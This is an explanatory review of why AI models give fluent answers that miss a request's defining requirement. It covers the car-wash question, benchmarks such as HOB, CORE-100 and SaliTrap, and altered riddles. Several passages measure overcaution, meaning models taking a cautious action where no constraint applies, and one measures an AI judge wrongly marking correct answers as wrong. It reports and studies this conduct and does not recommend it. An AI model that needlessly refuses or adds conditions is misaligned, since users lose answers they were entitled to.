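# Why fluent AI answers leave out the requirement that defines the request

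## What it means for a response to miss the point of a request

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, which are programs that generate text in reply to a prompt. They answer everyday questions in clear, well-organised prose, but a well-written response can still fail to answer the question. The usual example is a question that spread across social media in February 2026. A user who wants to wash a car writes: "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question once to each of 53 models, and 42 recommended walking because the distance is short and walking saves fuel. Those reasons are true, but a user who walks leaves the car at home, where the car wash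 can't clean it.

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for this defect, so this section defines its terms. A *request* is what the user wants done, including what the result needs to serve the user's purpose, whereas the prompt is only the words the user typed. A *constraint* is a condition that a response must meet. An explicit constraint is stated in the prompt ("in two paragraphs"), while an implicit one follows from the user's purpose, such as the need for the car to be present if the user wants it cleaned.

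Some constraints matter more than others. Suppose a user wants a vegetarian dinner menu on a single page. The user could still use a menu that runs to a page and a half, but not one built around roast lamb. "Vegetarian" is a *defining constraint*, meaning that a response that violates it does not answer the request, however good it is otherwise. Whether a constraint is defining depends on its purpose, not its form. A length limit hardly matters in a letter to a friend, but it is defining on an application form that cuts off text after 500 characters. An *omission failure* is a coherent response that leaves out something the request required. The failure is serious when the missing part was needed to satisfy a defining constraint.

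A *commission error* is something wrong in the response, such as a false statement. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, make the same distinction for programs that turn database entries into sentences. An omission leaves out important input, while a hallucination adds something the input does not support. They also count distortions, where an item appears but with a misspelt name or a wrong number. The distinction is less clear in practical advice. "Walk" is bad advice, and in that sense a commission error, but a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in the supporting sentences, because the fault is that the response left out a consideration.

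Refusals are different, since a user who gets one at least knows that no answer has come. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) needed finer categories for their benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method) of 1,145 tasks that cannot succeed as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They distinguish responses that name the obstacle and decline for a sound reason from those that decline without showing any understanding. They also distinguish responses that never mention the obstacle from those that mention it and go ahead anyway. This last category matters for the definition because it shows that a response can mention a constraint without meeting it.

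Partial compliance means that a response meets some constraints and misses others. An omission failure often looks like partial compliance when one counts the constraints, because the response may meet nine out of ten. The count doesn't show that the missing constraint was the main purpose of the request.

Finally, some requirements exist only in the user's head. If a diner needs step-free access and nothing in the prompt or its purpose suggests it, a recommendation that ignores stairs has not failed. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that models supply unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, and that underspecified prompts were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording. Whether a prompt implies a requirement depends partly on the reader. Even the car-wash question divided people, with 71.5% of the 10,000 who answered it for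 Wunderlich choosing to drive. Li and colleagues handle such disagreement by admitting a scenario to their main benchmark only if at least four of five raters agree on the right action. Some rule like this seems unavoidable, since it is hard to fault a model for missing an implicit constraint that most careful readers also miss.

### A test by deletion

One way to spot an omission failure is to remove the constraint from the request and check whether the same response fits just as well. If it does, the constraint probably had no effect on the response. For example, without the wish to wash the car, the request is only about how to cover 50 metres, and "walk" is an excellent answer to that.

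An implicit constraint has no phrase to delete, so removing it means changing the fact that creates it. Li and colleagues do this by changing the errand to buying a gift card at the car wash or, in another scenario, by replacing a couch with a lamp. In their *paired test*, they give a model both versions and compare the responses. This provides stronger evidence about the model than the deletion test does, because it shows whether the model's decision changes when the constraint is removed. However, the deletion test requires only the response that a reader already has.

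Translation researchers automated a version of it some years ago. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, took a source sentence X and its translation Y, deleted one phrase of X at a time, and had a translation model compute how probable Y was each time, as an average over the words or word pieces of Y:

score(Y | X) = (1/|Y|) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | X, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

If the translation Y scored higher with "after landing" deleted from the source, it had probably left that phrase out. The method found omissions better than a detector trained for the task, but it raised many false alarms. Human raters confirmed an omission in 36.3% of the source phrases it flagged for English–German and in 13.8% for Chinese–English, so a higher score with the shortened source is only a reason to check the translation again.

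Consider how the test fares by hand. A user asks for a fish restaurant near the station that is open on Mondays, and the response describes a bistro in loving detail, with the catch of the day, the prices and the terrace. The bistro closes on Mondays. Without the words "open on Mondays" the response would be faultless, so the verdict is clear. (Had the response been silent about opening hours and the bistro happened to open that day, the test would still have raised a flag, and a phone call would have cleared it.)

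In another case, someone wants a summary of a cookbook for a sister who cannot eat gluten, and the response sorts the recipes by season and difficulty. The sister's diet looks like a detail about the reader, but she needs to know which dishes she can eat. If the diet were deleted from the prompt, this summary would fit the request equally well, whereas a good summary would seem to give odd prominence to flour and soy sauce.

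In the third case, a student asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, without the theorem that every whole number above 1 factors into primes in exactly one way. A proof that uses the theorem is sound, so it fits the shortened request. So does the familiar argument from odd and even numbers, which respects the ban. The test therefore gives the same result for both proofs, though only the second does what the student asked. This constraint is a *prohibition*, and a response can comply with one without containing anything that shows it. (Some papers call it an "omission constraint", which is unrelated to omission failures.) Searching the proof for the theorem works better, but not always. A proof may rest on Euclid's lemma, which states that a prime dividing a product must divide one of the factors, and the uniqueness of prime factorisation follows from that lemma in a few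 lines. Whether such a proof counts as avoiding the theorem depends on why the student set the ban, which the prompt may not explain.

### How a model produces a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. The response ends when the model produces an end marker.

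This loop contains no checklist. An older kind of translation program kept a record of which source words it had translated and stopped only when it had covered them all, as Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*. The neural systems that replaced it stop at the end marker, even if they have left words untranslated. Chat models work the same way. Many current ones write out their reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning may include a list of requirements, but the same loop produces the list, so it can also leave out a requirement.

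*Attention* is the mechanism through which earlier text influences the next token. In the translation system that Tu and colleagues studied, the model assigns a weight αᵢⱼ to each source word j when it produces output word i, and forms the weighted sum sᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is a list of numbers representing the source word in its context. The weights add up to one, so a larger share for one phrase leaves less for the others. A low weight does not necessarily mean that the model has neglected a requirement, because current models compute many such sums side by side and in successive layers, and information that contributes little to one sum may contribute more to another. Even for their far smaller system, Tu and colleagues caution against reading a weight as the proportion of a word that has been translated, because each hⱼ also carries information from neighbouring words.

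Training sets the probabilities, and in its first and longest phase the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, much of it from the web. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this objective differs from following a user's instructions. Their remedy, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, has two parts. *Instruction tuning* continues the training on example responses, which in their case people wrote for about 13,000 prompts. In *preference training*, people first rank several responses to the same prompt, four to nine here. A second model, the reward model, learns from the rankings to score responses, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards responses that score well.

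Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to that of the unmodified GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. But the reward model used to train InstructGPT gives each response a single overall score. A missing requirement lowers that score only to the extent that people ranked such responses lower and the reward model learned that pattern.

### From dropped words to missed requests

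The idea that a text can read well without conveying what it should is much older than chatbots. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes 1993 tests by the US defence research agency DARPA that scored translations on *fluency*, whether the output reads like good English, and *adequacy*, whether it conveys what the original conveyed. A reader who doesn't know the source language can judge only fluency, so adequacy needs a separate measure.

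Neural translation systems showed that a fluent sentence can leave out part of its source. Tu and colleagues had two people assess a standard neural system's translations of 200 Chinese sentences. The system scored 3.54 for fluency and 3.06 for adequacy. It left 25.0% of the source words untranslated and translated 4.5% more than once. In one sentence about a basketball player's season, it dropped the clause giving the team's record. Keeping track of the attention already given to each source word cut the untranslated share to 16.7%. A year later, *Modeling Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reported 8.8% untranslated and 1.7% over-translated for its own baseline. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes systems that don't track attention this way as ones that "prefer fluency over adequacy". The systems behind these percentages have long since been replaced,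 but in 2022 Vamvas and Sennrich still described omission as the more frequent of the two errors.

Faille and colleagues studied where content gets lost in models that write short texts from database facts. Annotators checked 12,886 texts that a detection program had flagged and found at least one omitted item in 6,249. Four methods of picking the next token left out largely the same items, which is evidence that the omissions weren't due to chance in the choice of words. The omissions were also detectable in the output of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input before any text is written, so some of the loss happens at that stage. Most chat models have no separate encoder, so the result applies to them only loosely.

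A translation can be checked for omissions against its source text, because nearly everything in the source should reappear, but a response can't be checked against a request this way. A good answer need not mention the 50 metres, and the prompt may not include the condition that decides the answer. Judging a response therefore requires a view of what the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in their guidelines that a helpful response answers the question the user "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it".

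Labelers evaluating InstructGPT marked whether each response failed to follow the correct instruction or task, and whether it satisfied a constraint given in the instruction. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both measures, but its performance dropped when an instruction combined several explicit constraints, such as a request for a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

That film list shows the difficulty with two separate entries. Ten films set in Italy would violate a constraint and would also not be the list the user wanted, so a labeler could reasonably mark one fault or two. The separation works well for a constraint like "two paragraphs or less", but not for a defining constraint, which is part of the task.

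Later benchmarks have mostly kept the two separate. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes task accuracy, whether the core output is right, from compliance with rules about format, style or structure. This distinction is useful to engineers because it shows them which ability to work on. But when the paper compares six benchmarks, including its own, it lists the number of prompts, the types of constraint and the average number of constraints per prompt, which ranges from 1.54 to 10.5, and doesn't consider which constraint the user needs most. Its own overall score weights every constraint equally, so a response loses as much for missing a required marker at the start as for getting a product's price wrong. One of its 21 constraints, that the text address the main question of its intended readers, comes close to a defining constraint but counts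 no more than keeping paragraphs short.

The main limit of the evidence on missing requirements is that scores of this kind measure how often models drop conditions, and we cannot infer from them how often models drop the one that mattered. That rate might be lower, since the rest of a request often points towards its defining constraint, or higher where that constraint is implicit. A few benchmarks do isolate the defining constraint. In the 100 scenario pairs of Li and colleagues, changing one fact reverses the right action, so the constraint being tested always decides the answer. The same is true of the impossible tasks of Wu and colleagues, but they selected tasks that a strong model had already failed, so the failure rates don't estimate how often users meet the problem.

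## How a prominent detail outweighs an unstated requirement

Most models answer the car-wash question as if only the distance mattered. *Salience* is how strongly part of a prompt influences the response, whether or not it should, and the distance here is highly salient. A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model ignored the unstated requirement or considered it but gave it too little weight. Li and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by changing the distance and recording how the answer changed.

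### From 10 metres to 100 kilometres

Their test used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. With such a model, researchers can compute the exact probability of each possible next word and don't have to sample responses. Li and colleagues asked the car-wash question, added the word "Final:" where the response would begin, and compared the probabilities of the two answers:

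s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

This score is the log-odds of walking against driving. A positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. Each additional unit multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7, so a score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive".

At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question, with average scores between +2.2 and +13.8. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which favoured driving every time. Li and colleagues also tried two similar errands, to a petrol station and to a tyre shop. Over all three errands, the six failing models got 9 of 108 prompts right. (The tyre-shop question is a doubtful test, because the car has a flat tyre and driving on it could ruin the wheel. The team's own list of hidden constraints elsewhere gives driving on a flat as an example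 of a mistake.)

They then asked the car-wash question at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked at the same distances whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on the distance. For the car wash, driving is always right. If the constraint settled the matter, the car-wash score would stay below zero throughout, however the coffee-shop score behaved. In all seven models it instead fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee-shop score did, but from a lower starting point. The average gap between the two was between 2.0 and 10.1 log-odds, depending on the model. Approximately,

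s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

where d is the distance and δ is the negative shift that the constraint produces. The two curves have a correlation of at least 0.80 in every model, which is less impressive than it sounds, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. The better evidence is that no model's car-wash curve is flat.

| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Average shift | Coffee shop, first distance favouring "drive" | Car wash, first distance favouring "drive" |
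|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | none up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B shows why a fixed shift fails at short range. At 10 metres its score for the coffee shop is +8.4. Subtracting the average shift of 2.9 leaves +5.5, which is still more than 100 to 1 in favour of walking and close to the +4.9 that Li and colleagues measured for the car wash. The car-wash score is still positive at 50 metres. By 2 kilometres the preference for walking is weak enough for the same shift to reverse it. From 5 kilometres on, the score favours driving even for a coffee, so the model would get the car-wash question right without the constraint. Unless the curves cross zero again, the constraint changes this model's answer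 at only two of the 14 distances, 2 and 3 kilometres.

GPT-OSS-120B gets the question right at every distance, even though its constraint shift is slightly smaller than Qwen3-32B's, because it barely favours walking in the first place. At 10 metres its coffee-shop score is only +0.9, so a shift of 2.5 takes it below zero. Anyone who asked it only the car-wash question would conclude that it had reasoned about the car.

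These scores reflect what a model would answer without first writing out any reasoning. That may explain oddities such as GPT-OSS-20B favouring a walk to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, and the same model could give a better answer if it reasoned first. Li and colleagues also varied two other cues on six of the models: the price at a cheaper shop that can't provide the service, and the distance over which someone must carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the constraint again had similar shapes, but the shift between them was large enough that most models chose correctly at every value. So a constraint that only shifts the score can still produce the right answer every time if the shift is large compared with the cue's effect.

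### The requirement that something be there

To find out how widely this happens, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts. Each prompt combines a salient cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of hidden constraint. Presence constraints require an object to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. The other four concern what a person or tool can do (nobody can carry a sofa home on foot), whether a precondition holds, whether the business offers the service, and whether the plan is possible given a necessary step or opening hours.

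Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic prompts in which the constraint applied. They averaged 61.5% on presence constraints, compared with 81.7% to 93.3% on the other kinds, and presence was the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Accuracy fell as the cue got stronger, as the distance experiment would predict. In 19 scenarios with three versions each, accuracy was 84.3% with a weak cue, 76.1% with a medium one and 70.0% with a strong one ("literally 50 meters from my front door").

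Tang (2026), in *BrainBench*, found the same weak spot with different questions. One of them asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat mended. Eight models averaged 40% on this category, and GPT-4o got none of it right. The category contains only five questions, so the exact figure means little. (Tang gives ten runs per question, but also 300 responses per model to 100 questions, which would be three.)

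None of this work explains why presence is the hard case. The difficulty doesn't seem to arise just because the tempting action is physically possible, as walking to a car wash is and carrying a sofa isn't. Walking to a shop that doesn't offer the service is also possible, and models do much better on those questions.

### Testing whether the constraint made the difference

A model that answers "drive" may be using the requirement that the car be there, or it may answer "drive" to most questions of this type. In HOB, 11 of the 14 models did worse on prompts without the constraint, which is reason to suspect the second explanation. But the rewritten prompts differed from the originals in too many ways to settle the point. Li and colleagues checked 100 pairs, and only 4 met the standard they later adopted for a minimal change.

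The 100 scenario pairs described earlier, such as the couch and the lamp, form their second benchmark, CORE-100, and all meet that standard. Ten models chose between two labelled options seven times per prompt, and a program extracted each choice.

Two rates summarise the results. Let p_A be the rate at which a model takes the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applies, and p_R the rate at which it takes that same action when the constraint is gone. *Selectivity* is the difference:

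S = p_A − p_R

A model that always responds to the constraint scores 1, and a model that ignores it scores 0. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions. When the constraint is gone the other action is right, so accuracy there is 1 − p_R, and

B = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S)/2

An ordinary benchmark, which asks only questions where the constraint applies, reports p_A. Subtracting B from it gives

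p_A − B = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

The term p_R is now an error rate because it measures how often a model applied a constraint that wasn't there, while 1 − p_A measures how often it missed a real one. An ordinary benchmark therefore overstates balanced accuracy whenever the first error is more common than the second.

A model that always picked the cautious option would have p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. It would score 100% on the ordinary benchmark, but its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%, the same as random guessing. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 shows a much milder form of this bias. It respected the constraint in every sample where one applied (p_A = 1.000), but it also took the cautious action in 18.4% of samples where none applied (p_R = 0.184). Its selectivity is therefore 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816 and its balanced accuracy is (1 + 0.816)/2 = 0.908, which is 0.092 below its ordinary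 score. It ranked first of the ten models on ordinary accuracy and fourth on balanced accuracy.

| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cautious (imaginary) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
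| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Ordinary accuracy overstated the performance of all ten models by 0.043 to 0.111. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, but the comparison favours the raters because the benchmark excluded scenarios on which they disagreed.

Missing the constraint is usually worse for a user than applying it needlessly, but selectivity weights the two mistakes equally. Someone who drives when they could have walked wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. Only a missed constraint is an omission failure. p_R is useful because it shows how much of a good p_A reflects the constraint and how much reflects general caution.

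The misses were again mostly about presence. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for the 16 presence scenarios and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other four kinds, while needless caution was about equally common in all five. Li and colleagues write that frontier models "have not solved the car-wash problem", but their figures for individual models are more mixed. GPT-5.4 respected presence constraints in 47% of samples and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 in 96%. Those last four models' main remaining error was seeing a constraint where there was none. The figures date from July 2026, and none of HOB, CORE-100 and BrainBench includes a model released since September 2026.

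Graders can make the same error. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, on 480 CORE-100 responses from which the program had already extracted the choice. When the judge's instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the program on all 480. The team then added a description of the scenario's constraint, using the same description for both versions of the pair. The judge still agreed with the program on all 360 responses to prompts where the constraint applied. But it agreed on only 25 of the 120 responses to prompts without the constraint, and it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers as wrong. A benchmark that used such a judge would report that models were needlessly cautious when they were not.

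### Seeing the obstacle and going ahead

Some responses mention the requirement and then disregard it. SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of impossible tasks, measures how often this happens. Along with the obstacle, its tasks, originally in Chinese, contain an average of six numbers that make them look like calculation problems. In one, a worker must move 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, and the user asks how many trips this takes and what they cost. The right response points out that the sand would run out of the funnel.

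The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the obstacle and declined in 54.8% of tasks. Eight models did so in fewer than 30%. The researchers kept only tasks that had already made a strong model fail, so these rates don't represent everyday use. They tested the tasks on a rotating group of four strong models and, where those four had spotted the obstacle, had another model disguise it further. All four are also among the 12, so the selection may have lowered their scores more than those of the other eight.

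GLM-5.1 identified the obstacle and declined in 27.1% of tasks. In another 44.0%, it identified the obstacle early and carried out the task anyway. Wu and colleagues report a compliance rate of 86.2% when the model identified the obstacle, but their calculation excludes the responses in which it did so and declined. With those included, GLM-5.1 went ahead in about six in ten of the tasks where it identified the obstacle, compared with about one in five for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude carried out 31.1% of all tasks without raising any objection, compared with 28.6% for GLM-5.1, so Claude's advantage came from acting on the obstacles it noticed, not from noticing more of them.

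Models avoided each of the four types of obstacle in the benchmark less often when tasks contained more numbers. This agrees with the distance experiment but is weaker evidence, because Li and colleagues changed the distance within a fixed question, while Wu and colleagues compared different tasks. Tasks with more numbers may be harder for other reasons.

Wu and colleagues tested whether models lack the relevant fact or have it and fail to use it. They took the tasks in which four models had recognised the obstacle but still complied, removed the user's errand and the numbers, and asked only whether the central claim was physically possible. The models gave a sound answer in 90.1% to 96.5% of cases. The researchers conclude that the task's framing suppresses knowledge that the models have. That seems right for these cases, but it is hardly surprising, since the models had already mentioned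 the obstacle the first time. The experiment didn't include responses that never mentioned the obstacle. It also didn't include any true claims, so a model inclined to answer "impossible" to everything would have done well.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for the unstated constraint inside two open-weight models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, to tell whether the constraint applied. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then gave each model a prompt that stated the constraint, saved the model's internal state, and inserted that state while the model processed a version that left the constraint out. This shifted the log-odds by 6.4 towards the right option in Qwen3-14B but had no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

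They infer that the models represent the constraint but don't always use it in the decision. The probe supports this only weakly. The scenarios derive from HOB, and if the constraint-free versions resemble HOB's rewrites, the probe could have detected differences in wording instead of the constraint. The insertion experiment is better evidence because it changed the answer, but only in one of the two models. They altered only one layer of each network and note that a broader intervention might also have worked on GPT-OSS-20B.

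### Whether better prompts help

If models have the relevant fact but don't use it, prompting them to consider it before answering should help, and several studies report large gains from such prompts. Wu and colleagues began each task with a short instruction to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible. This raised the rate of justified refusals from 25.9% to 57.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 13.4% to 42.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

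Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 trials for each of six prompts. With no added instructions, the model never recommended driving. When instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result in that order, it answered correctly in 17 trials. Jo attributes the gain to the "task" step. In all 17 correct responses, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it had described it in terms of the person. This explanation fits how a model generates text, since each new token depends on what the model has already written. Facts alone helped much less. When the prompt included the fact that the user's car was parked in the driveway, the model recommended driving in 6 of 20 trials.

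A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), reports 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same instruction on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jo didn't test that model without the instruction, so some of the improvement may be due to the model. When the instruction was placed within a 60-line prompt from a commercial interview coach, none of 20 answers were correct with one user profile and six of 20 were correct with another. Jo suspects that the line "Lead with specifics" pushes the model to state its conclusion before it reasons. In one informal test, the response opened with "Walk", then set out the situation and task, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. That response fits the explanation, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways.

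On CORE-100 the gains almost disappear. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: think step by step, list the conditions that the goal requires, and break the goal into steps. Only one of these 12 preplanned comparisons showed a reliable improvement in selectivity. DeepSeek R1 gained 0.041 when told to break the goal into steps. Half of the 12 estimates were negative. A fourth instruction, kept out of the main analysis, told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource in the prompt was missing. It raised DeepSeek R1's rate of needless caution by 31 percentage points and barely changed its accuracy on constrained prompts.

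None of the favourable studies included prompts without the constraint, which is an obvious weakness. Every SaliTrap task is impossible, so an instruction that makes a model quicker to find fault with any request will raise its score. Jo never tested an errand that doesn't require the car, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The instruction may have led Claude to think about the car, or it may only have made Claude more likely to recommend driving for any errand. Jo's observation about how the model worded the task favours the first explanation, but it can't replace the missing comparison.

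But missing controls don't explain the whole disagreement. If the instructions only made models more cautious, they should still have raised p_A on CORE-100 wherever it had room to rise. GPT-5.4 had room, since it missed about half of the presence constraints and almost nothing else, yet none of the instructions raised its p_A by more than 0.004.

The answer format may be part of the reason. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the response, so a model that doesn't reason beforehand chooses before it has listed any conditions. Jo blames this order for the failures in the long prompt. It would also explain why only DeepSeek R1, which always reasons before it answers, benefited. HOB, which allowed free-form answers, gives this idea some support. In HOB, listing conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten samples from 71.8% to 82.4% when the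 constraint applied, and from 58.9% to 70.9% when it didn't. But the same instruction lowered Llama 4 Scout's share from 66.9% to 57.0% when the constraint applied, and HOB's pairs and grading are less reliable than CORE-100's.

Li, Krishnan and Padman reported much greater harm when they tested the same four kinds of instruction on ten models with data from May 2026. Average accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points where the constraint applied but fell by more than 40 where it didn't. Thinking step by step lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 40 points on constraint-free prompts, compared with about 1 point on CORE-100. However, a single AI judge graded all the responses in their test. The instructions made models mention the constraint far more often, and a judge that treated a mention as a recommendation would have marked many correct answers wrong. The smaller CORE-100 figures are therefore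 safer to rely on, because they don't depend on a judge.

Stating the constraint in the prompt was the only change that reliably helped on CORE-100. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 percentage points, compared with adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's colour. GPT-OSS-120B gained 12 points and Qwen3-32B 11. Models that rarely missed the constraint gained little. But this is of limited use to the person asking, who would have to know the decisive fact and realise that the model might overlook it. A general instruction would avoid that problem if it worked. The natural test would be to run Jo's instruction on the CORE-100 pairs and let the model write out the task before it chooses.

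## How a familiar question replaces the one that was asked

In an old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The trick is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse has answered the riddle from its training instead of the one in the prompt. In the car-wash question, a detail in the prompt outweighed the requirement. Here, the requirement competes with the answer that usually follows this kind of question.

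### Why the typical answer can win

Bayes' rule shows how strong that competition can be. Let x be the request without the constraint, c the constraint and y a response. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, who use the rule to design a training reward, write the probability of a response as

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

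The denominator is the same for every response, so p(y | x, c) is proportional to p(c | y, x) times p(y | x). Here p(c | y, x) measures how well the constraint fits the response, and p(y | x) is how likely the response would be if nobody had mentioned the constraint.

Suppose that without the constraint a model gives 99 typical answers for every compliant one, and that adding the constraint multiplies the odds of a compliant answer by 50. The odds are then 99 to 50, so the model still gives a typical answer about 66% of the time. If the constraint multiplies the odds by 500 instead, the share of typical answers falls to about 17%. Compliant answers become the majority only when the multiplier exceeds 99. Software that always picks the most probable answer would switch from the typical answer to the compliant one at that point.

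The typical answer starts with a lead of 4.6 in log-odds, and a 50-fold factor reduces that lead by 3.9, the same kind of shift that the car-wash sweep measured. For a defining constraint, p(c | y, x) should be zero for every response that violates it. If it were, no initial lead could keep such a response ahead.

This arithmetic describes the distribution of a model's outputs, not a circuit inside the model that stores the two factors and multiplies them. The factor of 50 is the ratio between the odds with the constraint and the odds without it, so the rule fits any model. The rule becomes informative when researchers measure both sets of odds, or change one and hold the other fixed.

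### Puzzles with one detail changed

Altered puzzles keep the familiar wording but change a detail that reverses the answer. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. Nine models, all running without extended reasoning, answered every version ten times. They got 84.9% of the originals right but only 50.7% of the altered riddles, and in 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles they had looked for a trick. The 100 human participants showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles right. A question like "How is this possible?" invites a search for a trick, but the participants saw the same wording and still got most of the altered riddles right.

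The team also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked for the rest word for word. The more of a riddle a model could recite, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But recall isn't the only factor. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost verbatim, yet Claude solved 34.6% of the altered riddles and Gemini solved 86.0%.

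Models can do worse on a well-known puzzle after it has been made easier, so difficulty probably doesn't explain why they fail altered puzzles. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make the answers obvious. One original puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both take on the third colour, and the puzzle asks whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons, so each can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the originals and 19.6% of the easy versions. The company's reasoning model o3 solved 87.6% and 74.2%.

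For 64 of the easy puzzles, the researchers then kept the logic but changed the story, turning the chameleons into football fans. All nine models in this comparison improved, GPT-4o from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors, but GPT-4o still missed almost half of the reworded puzzles.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, altered the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant who wants the car picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal an animal, and the contestant should switch. In theirs, the contestant wants one valuable sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary sheep behind another door. The host randomly opens one of the unpicked doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the valuable sheep, the host had to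 reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant picked the car, the host would have revealed the ordinary one only half the time. The odds are therefore 2 to 1 that the contestant already has the valuable sheep and should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the correct answer to the usual version.

The typical answer to a question can differ from a well-known research finding. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on policy questions and found that the number of citations to the underlying research didn't predict accuracy. Models were right only 39% of the time about a widely cited study of fines for parents who collect their children late from daycare. This counts against the idea that models look up well-known results. It is compatible with the arithmetic above if the typical answer is the intuitive one, that fines make parents more punctual, rather than the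 study's well-known finding that they don't.

### Instructions that go against training habits

Training can also make models tend to respond in one style, whatever the question. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can depart from the conventions of instruction tuning, in which annotators usually write correct and neatly formatted responses. It has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese, including requests for code without comments, text with intentional flaws and deliberately wrong answers. AI judges scored the results after being tuned until they reached 98% accuracy on responses that experts had graded.

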